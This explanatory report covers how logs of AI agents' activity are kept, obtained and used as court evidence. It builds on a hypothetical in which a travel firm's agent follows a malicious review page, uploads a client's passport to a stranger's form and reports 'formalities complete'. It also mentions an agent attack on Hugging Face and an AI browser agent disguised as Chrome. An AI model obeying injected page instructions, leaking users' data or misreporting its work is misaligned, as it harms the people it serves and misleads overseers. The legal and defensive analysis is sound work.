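A deployer can encrypt the content of its log and divide the key so that no single party can read it. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published a simple way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The software chooses a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives one point on it to each of three parties:

- The deployer gets (1, 10).
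- The user gets (2, 13).
- An independent body gets (3, 16).

Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One point isn't enough, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about where the line crosses.

With this arrangement, the travel firm couldn't read old conversations by itself, and the user and the independent body could open the log even if the firm refused. A separate key for each run would let them open the passport run and leave the others closed. But nobody can search the encrypted content. With split keys, Anthropic would have needed a second party's help to open each of the 481 million transcripts it searched for incidents. The deployer therefore has to leave some fields, such as destinations, unencrypted, or investigators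 won't know which runs to open. If two of the three parties lose their shares, nobody can recover the content.

#### Redaction that keeps hashes

A deployer can keep sensitive text, such as a client's passport number, in a separate store and record only its hash in the log. The deployer can then delete the text and leave the hash in place, and the log will still pass its tamper check. If the entry's hash covered the text itself, deleting the text would make the entry fail that check.

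The software should combine the passport number with a long random value before hashing it, and store that value separately, so that a computer can't guess the number from the hash. Anyone with the original number and the random value can later prove that they match the entry. If the firm also deletes the random value, the hash becomes practically useless for identifying the client, and nobody can prove a match. Investigators also can no longer search the deleted text.

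#### Access only when there is a need

Companies can also keep a detailed log but restrict who sees it. Chan and colleagues distinguish between statistics, records without names, and records that identify people. They suggest giving each investigator only the information the task requires. To see records that identify people, an investigator might have to show a compelling need or get an independent adjudicator's approval. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the court faulted the 2006 directive for lacking this kind of safeguard.

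Even statistics can identify someone. If a report shows that one agent in a small town uploaded a passport in March, neighbours might guess whose it was. The broad categories that Pustozerova and colleagues propose for public reports should therefore each cover several incidents. The researchers mention European aviation as a model because its rules require people to report safety incidents but also require the removal of identifying details.

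The drawback of restricted access is that investigators must know what to ask for. The police who found the passport form could ask deployers whether any of their agents had uploaded files to it. Each deployer could search its own log and hand over only the matching entries, so the police would not see the logs of people whose agents never used the form. Someone who knows only that a passport leaked could not search for a particular form, and would have to read everything the agent did with the scan.

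#### A mixed arrangement for the travel firm

The travel firm could combine several of these measures. It could encrypt full content and delete most of it after 30 days, but keep destinations, receipt numbers and fingerprints for two years under codes instead of names. When an agent sends a file to a destination it has never used before, the firm could also keep the content of that run for two years.

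When the debt collector's letter arrived in September, the firm could look up the client's code, find upload K-5521 and compare its fingerprint with the scan's. The firm would also still have the review page that asked for the passport. The form host would have deleted its upload record, but if the form's owner still had an account there, the host might be able to identify them.

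## Obtaining logs and using them as evidence

The travel firm's two-year record of destinations and receipt numbers helps the client only if she can get a copy. She has no log of her own. The firm, its model provider, the form host and the lender each hold part of the record, and none has much reason to volunteer it.

She can start with the lender, since it is the only company she knows was involved. It may still have the image of her passport and the network address the application came from. She can then make an access request to the travel firm, which may leave out details about other travellers but can't refuse the whole request because of them. The form host stores uploads for its customer, so it can probably refer her to that customer, who may be the thief.

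Companies can secure access to logs in advance by contract. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, suggests checking whether agreements with model providers and other suppliers require those suppliers to report incidents that begin in their systems. The travel firm could also negotiate a right to see the provider's logs, but the client has no such contract.

### Stopping the deletion

Scheduled deletion continues during disputes over access, so the client should send every log holder a preservation letter early, asking it to suspend deletion. In the United States, the letter doesn't by itself create a duty to preserve records. However, a company that can reasonably expect to be part of a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, and the letter makes it hard to claim that it didn't expect one. The form host and the model provider are less likely to be sued, so they can often ignore the letter until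 they receive a court order.

The US Stored Communications Act, which governs data held by many online services, lets police and other government agencies require a provider to keep the records it already has for 90 days. They can renew the request for another 90 days.

A letter that asks only for "the log" could miss most of the evidence. Losey's *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* recommends preserving the raw records, the model and its settings, the decisions people made, and any reconstruction an AI system produced afterwards. The client doesn't know the run number, but she can give her name, the dates and her hotel booking. She should also ask for copies of the web pages the agent read, any sub-agents' transcripts and the firm's network records.

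#### If the firm deletes the log anyway

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets out what a US federal court can do when a party to a lawsuit loses electronic records. It applies only if the party should have preserved the records for the lawsuit and failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and if the records cannot be restored or replaced.

Suppose the client had learned of the loan earlier and written to the firm on 20 August, but the firm's software deleted the log on schedule on 2 September because nobody told the engineers. If the loss harmed her case, the court could order measures to repair it, such as letting her present evidence about the missing log. The court could not tell the jury to assume that the log would have hurt the firm, or enter judgment against the firm without a trial, unless it found that the firm intended to deprive her of the evidence. Intent would be much clearer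 if a manager had read her letter and brought the deletion forward.

The form host's record might prove that the upload arrived, but it could not replace the parts of the lost log that covered the review page and the employee's instruction. Rule 37(e) would not help her if the firm had deleted the log before it had any reason to expect a claim. The rule also does not penalise a firm simply for never having kept a log.

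### Courts, police and regulators

The table shows the main ways to reach the records. The details vary by country.

| Route | Who can use it | What it could obtain | Likely objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access request | The client | Her own data; names of recipients | Other people's privacy |
| Disclosure by an opponent in a lawsuit | The client, if she sues the firm | The full run, including the review page | Irrelevance, cost, legal privilege |
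| Court order or subpoena to an outsider | The client | The name of the form's owner | Cost; laws on stored communications |
| Warrant | Police | Uploaded files, messages, sign-in addresses | Weak grounds; too broad a request |
| Regulator's demand | A data protection authority | The firm's logs and security records | Limits of the regulator's powers; legal privilege |
| Cross-border request | Mainly police and courts | Records in another country | Conflict with that country's law |

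Legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers. If the firm's lawyers commission a report on the upload, the firm may be able to withhold the report. But the firm can't make an ordinary activity log privileged by sending it to a lawyer. A firm can also object that a log contains trade secrets, but courts often respond by restricting who may read it.

The client can't sue the form's owner by name until she knows who that is. In England, she could ask for a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires someone who became innocently involved in wrongdoing to help identify the wrongdoer. In the United States, she could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to let her subpoena the form host for the customer's details.

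The Stored Communications Act generally prevents the services it covers from giving private litigants the content of stored communications, even in response to a subpoena, but it lets them disclose a customer's name and address. Police can obtain the content with a warrant. It is less clear how the Act applies to a model provider's record of an agent's run.

Complaining to a data protection authority may be the client's cheapest option. The authority can order the travel firm to supply information that she could not get herself. But it may have too many complaints to investigate hers, and it may not show her everything it finds.

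#### Records in another country

Suppose the travel firm is in the EU and the form host is in the United States. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in most EU countries have been able to send an order for electronic evidence directly to a provider that offers services in the EU, without going through another government. The provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. The authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days, and can extend this by 30. These orders are only for criminal cases. The form host could also object that US law forbids it to hand over the content.

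The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities require a US provider to produce data it stores abroad. For a civil case in Europe, the client could ask a US federal court to order a company in that court's district to provide evidence, but the Stored Communications Act would still apply. A request from one government to another can take months, and the form host may delete its record in that time.

### The New York Times orders

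The best-known conflict between the need for AI logs and users' privacy arose in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had used its articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. The newspaper wanted users' conversations to find out what ChatGPT had told them. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the newspaper's first demand, in May 2025, was for 1.4 billion conversations.

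| Date | Court's decision or change |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise delete |
| 26 June 2025 | District Judge Sidney Stein rejects OpenAI's objection |
| 26 September 2025 | OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted chats ends |
| 7 November 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to produce 20 million chats |
| 2 December 2025 | Wang refuses to reconsider |
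| 5 January 2026 | Stein affirms the order |
| 9 March 2026 | Wang orders OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs |

#### Keeping deleted chats

The preservation order covered chats that users had deleted. According to Futurism, the Times argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might delete their history afterwards. OpenAI objected that complying would break its privacy commitments. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that Stein was not persuaded, partly because OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings.

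The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers, or customers of OpenAI's programming interface (API) with zero data retention agreements. For the users it did cover, the delete button stopped working as promised for more than four months, although they were not involved in the lawsuit.

#### Handing over 20 million chats

The 20 million chats came from a random sample covering December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers were exempt. OpenAI removed or masked identifying details and added access controls intended to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats.

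OpenAI had proposed to search the sample and produce only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. The court rejected this proposal, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that Wang considered the logs relevant both to the alleged infringement and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence. A search could have found chats that reproduced articles, but the plaintiffs would have needed the rest of the sample to calculate how common those chats were.

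Wang refused to reconsider, writing that OpenAI had not shown how the disclosure endangered users' privacy, given the removal of identifying details and a protective order (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). Stein agreed that she had balanced privacy and relevance adequately, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Removing names doesn't fully answer the privacy objection, because people describe their jobs, illnesses and families in chats, and an acquaintance might recognise them.

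The additional 88 million logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI says it has complied with the order for the 20 million chats. The lawsuit was ongoing in October 2026, with much of the argument now about whether training on the articles was fair use.

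#### What carries over to agents

These orders concerned chat logs, and the sample ended before OpenAI released its first browser agent, Operator, in January 2025. The exemption for API customers also excluded many agents that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

The orders show that courts can make a company keep logs it promised to delete, and can let one side see millions of conversations from people who are not part of the case. An agent's log would raise harder questions because it can contain working passwords, other companies' files and messages from people who never agreed to any AI company's terms.

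A random sample would also be nearly useless to the passport client because she needs one particular run. Removing identifying details could erase the receipt number that connects that run to the form. The search that OpenAI offered the Times would suit her much better. It would also expose far fewer people's data, so a court should find it easier to order.

### Getting a log admitted

A judge decides whether a log is admissible, meaning that the court may consider it. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, then decides how much weight to give it. A log may be admissible even if gaps make it weak evidence.

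#### Authentication

In a US federal court, the client must first authenticate the log by showing that it is what she claims it is. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept that claim. An engineer from the travel firm could testify that the file came from the agent's log storage. Alternatively, Rule 901(b)(9) allows a witness to describe the logging system and show that it produces accurate results.

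Under Rule 902, a qualified person's written certificate can authenticate logs without the engineer testifying in court. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system produced, and Rule 902(14) covers copies, which experts usually check by comparing hashes. The other side must receive notice and a chance to challenge the certificate. The tamper-evident logs described earlier could make such a challenge harder to sustain.

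A certificate under Rule 902(13) can authenticate a machine-generated record, but it doesn't establish that the record is reliable. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the federal evidence rules, emphasises this in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Rule 901(b)(9) mixes authenticity with reliability by mentioning accuracy. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, rulemakers have discussed the consequences of repealing that rule, and repeal could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

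The Hugging Face attack illustrates the difference. Losey quotes a warning from one of the agents involved that anyone could post on their message board under another agent's name. An authentic copy of the board could therefore still contain false names.

#### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the current trial or hearing, offered to prove that the statement is true. US courts generally exclude it unless an exception applies, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. A single agent log can contain several kinds of statement.

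| Part of the log | Who produced it | Probable treatment in a US court |
|---|---|---|
| Upload at 10:16:31, receipt K-5521 | Software | Not hearsay |
| "Move the client's booking" | Employee | Usually not hearsay, because an instruction asserts nothing |
| Review page's request for a passport | Page's author | Not hearsay if it only shows what the agent read |
| "Formalities complete" | AI model | Probably not hearsay under current rules |
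| "The page tricked the agent" | Engineer, in a note added later | Hearsay unless an exception applies |

In 2015, a US appeals court ruled that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed at a set of coordinates was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. Furman reaches a similar conclusion about AI output, since cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

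Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University. Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. He proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts could use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which to admit. Under this approach, the agent's message "formalities complete" would need an exception to be admitted, which seems sensible because it is a claim that may be false. It is less clear how the definition would treat the tool calls, which the model also writes.

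The business-records exception covers records that a company makes at or near the time of an event, as a regular part of its business, from information supplied by someone with knowledge. A custodian's testimony or a written certificate can show that a record meets these conditions, though the other side can still argue that the record is untrustworthy. The exception could cover an employee's routine note that a client had approved an upload. It wouldn't make a stranger's web page admissible as proof that its contents were true, because the stranger had no duty to the company to be accurate. An explanation that the company wrote with a lawsuit in mind would also be unlikely to qualify.

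#### The proposed rule on AI output

Proposed Rule 707 is meant for AI output that a party offers without an expert, when the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output meets the standards that already apply to expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The party would normally need an expert to show this, although the latest draft lets a court accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances.

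Most entries in an activity log would probably fall outside Rule 707, since an entry such as "uploaded 412,806 bytes" records an event rather than an expert opinion. The rule is more likely to cover an AI-written reconstruction of the log, since the model reading the log can make mistakes, as METR found. If a company offered such a reconstruction through an employee who had only run the program, Rule 707 would require the company to prove that the method was reliable. Under the draft committee note, courts should also consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

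The proposed rule is a long way from taking effect. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, so the revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead. On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance that draft until it had heard from technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving toward shelving the project.

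The committee is also drafting a Rule 901(c) for evidence that may have been fabricated with generative AI. A challenger would need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The draft covers text, so it could apply to a forged log.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee held a panel on deepfakes on 15 October but has not approved the draft. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, has suggested a list of warning signs, including inconsistent timestamps, missing original files and gaps in the record of who handled the evidence. Courts should be especially careful with timestamps, because two genuine records can show different times for the same event if their clocks differ, as in the passport case.

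### What an expert would say about the log

Once the log is admitted, an expert can help the jury decide how much weight to give it. In the passport case, the expert could testify about:

- which software wrote the entries, and whether the agent or an employee could have changed them
- how the investigator copied the log, and whether the copy's hash matches the original
- why receipt K-5521 belongs to the firm's upload and K-5520 does not
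- what share of the agent's activity the log captures, and which actions it tends to miss
- how often the logging software makes errors, and how the expert tested it.

The expert should be able to explain each answer and its limits. Knowing how the logging software works would not qualify the expert to say that the upload caused the loan fraud, or to say what the model intended.

A jury may still trust a log too much because a computer produced it. The draft note to Rule 707 suggests that judges consider warning juries that machine-generated evidence can be wrong. Such a warning seems wise for agent logs even without the rule, especially when nobody has estimated how much activity the logs omit.

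### The Post Office Horizon scandal

British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices in cases that relied on data from Horizon, an accounting system developed by Fujitsu. Horizon showed shortfalls in their branches, and prosecutors treated these as evidence of theft or false accounting. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

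English criminal law had made computer records easy to use as evidence. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, partly because it was burdensome, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Defendants therefore had to raise doubt about a system they had little access to.

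Fujitsu kept better records, including audit data and a log of known errors, that might have helped defendants, but the Post Office often failed to obtain or disclose them. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon before she went to prison in 2010. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others.

Presuming that the computer worked correctly would be even riskier for AI agents. Suppose the travel firm accused its employee of ordering the passport upload, relying on a sub-agent's transcript that labelled the instruction "user". The parent agent had actually written the instruction, and OpenClaw can label such instructions this way. The logging software could be working as designed, and the employee would still need the parent's transcript to prove her innocence. The presumption wouldn't address this mistake, because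 the error is in how people interpret the record.

A fairer rule would require anyone relying on a log to disclose its known errors, its gaps and who could change it. From January to April 2025, the UK's Ministry of Justice consulted on the use of software-generated evidence in criminal cases. By the end of that year, the government had not replaced the presumption that computers work correctly.

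### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive can shift the consequences of missing evidence onto the company being sued. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence.

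A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over millions of unexplained log entries might not satisfy the order.

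The directive includes several presumptions that help the claimant:

- If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
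- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can try to rebut all of these.

#### If the company kept no log

A court can order a company to disclose only evidence at its disposal. A developer that never kept a log could therefore argue that it has withheld nothing, and the first presumption might not apply. The directive's recitals close part of this gap with the example of a product that lacks the legally required means to record information about its operation. The AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems would be such a requirement, but it does not apply yet.

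Keeping no log to avoid liability could also hurt the developer. The claimant might then face excessive difficulties in proving her case, which would ease her burden of proof, and the developer would have little evidence to rebut a presumption.

However, the directive would probably not help the passport client. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim didn't use professionally. A fraudulent debt or a loss of privacy is not enough by itself. The directive would be more useful to someone whose agent followed instructions on a web page and deleted the family's photographs.

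The travel firm is also an unlikely defendant because it used the agent but may not have built or substantially modified it. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have let victims seek evidence from companies using high-risk AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Incident reports

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the national authority once it establishes that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate the incident. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause.

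Pustozerova and colleagues note that this duty depends on harm, so a successful attack on an agent does not trigger it unless the attack causes a kind of harm that the Act lists. Some providers that build both the model and the system report to the EU's AI Office instead.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models adds commitments for signatories that make the most capable models. Commitment 9 sets deadlines similar to those of Article 73, and a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Companies must describe the chain of events, send updates while the incident continues, and keep the relevant documentation for at least five years. This could preserve an agent's log long after its normal deletion date, but only if somebody recognises the incident before then.

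Neither duty would help the passport client much, since the travel agent is not a high-risk system and these reports go to regulators rather than victims. Data protection law is more useful to her because it requires the firm to tell her without undue delay if it discovers the upload and the breach is likely to put her at high risk. She might then learn about the form before anyone applied for a loan.

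### Lawsuits over agents

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Logs could be important evidence on that claim, because what OpenAI could foresee depends partly on what its staff knew before July. The agents' messages from May and June could reveal any warning signs, and alerts and staff messages could show who noticed them.

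Losey reports that OpenAI's investigation involved more than seven billion logs. California could ask for far more than the 30 reasoning excerpts in METR's public report, and OpenAI could object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or working attacks. A court could respond by allowing only experts to see the material, much as it restricted access to the ChatGPT conversations. The AI-written analyses of the logs could also become evidence, so OpenAI would need to preserve the instructions it gave the models and the transcripts they analyzed.

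Lowenstein Sandler points out that plaintiffs in such cases, who must prove what happened, may depend on the defendant to keep the log and search it properly. In both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, the company whose agents caused the harm held the main record.

The service provider can also be the plaintiff. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI browser, Comet, whose agent shops through customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon alleges that Perplexity disguised the agent's visits as those of an ordinary Chrome browser. In a dispute like this, Amazon's records can show what happened in an account, but Perplexity's may be needed to show whether the customer or the agent did it.
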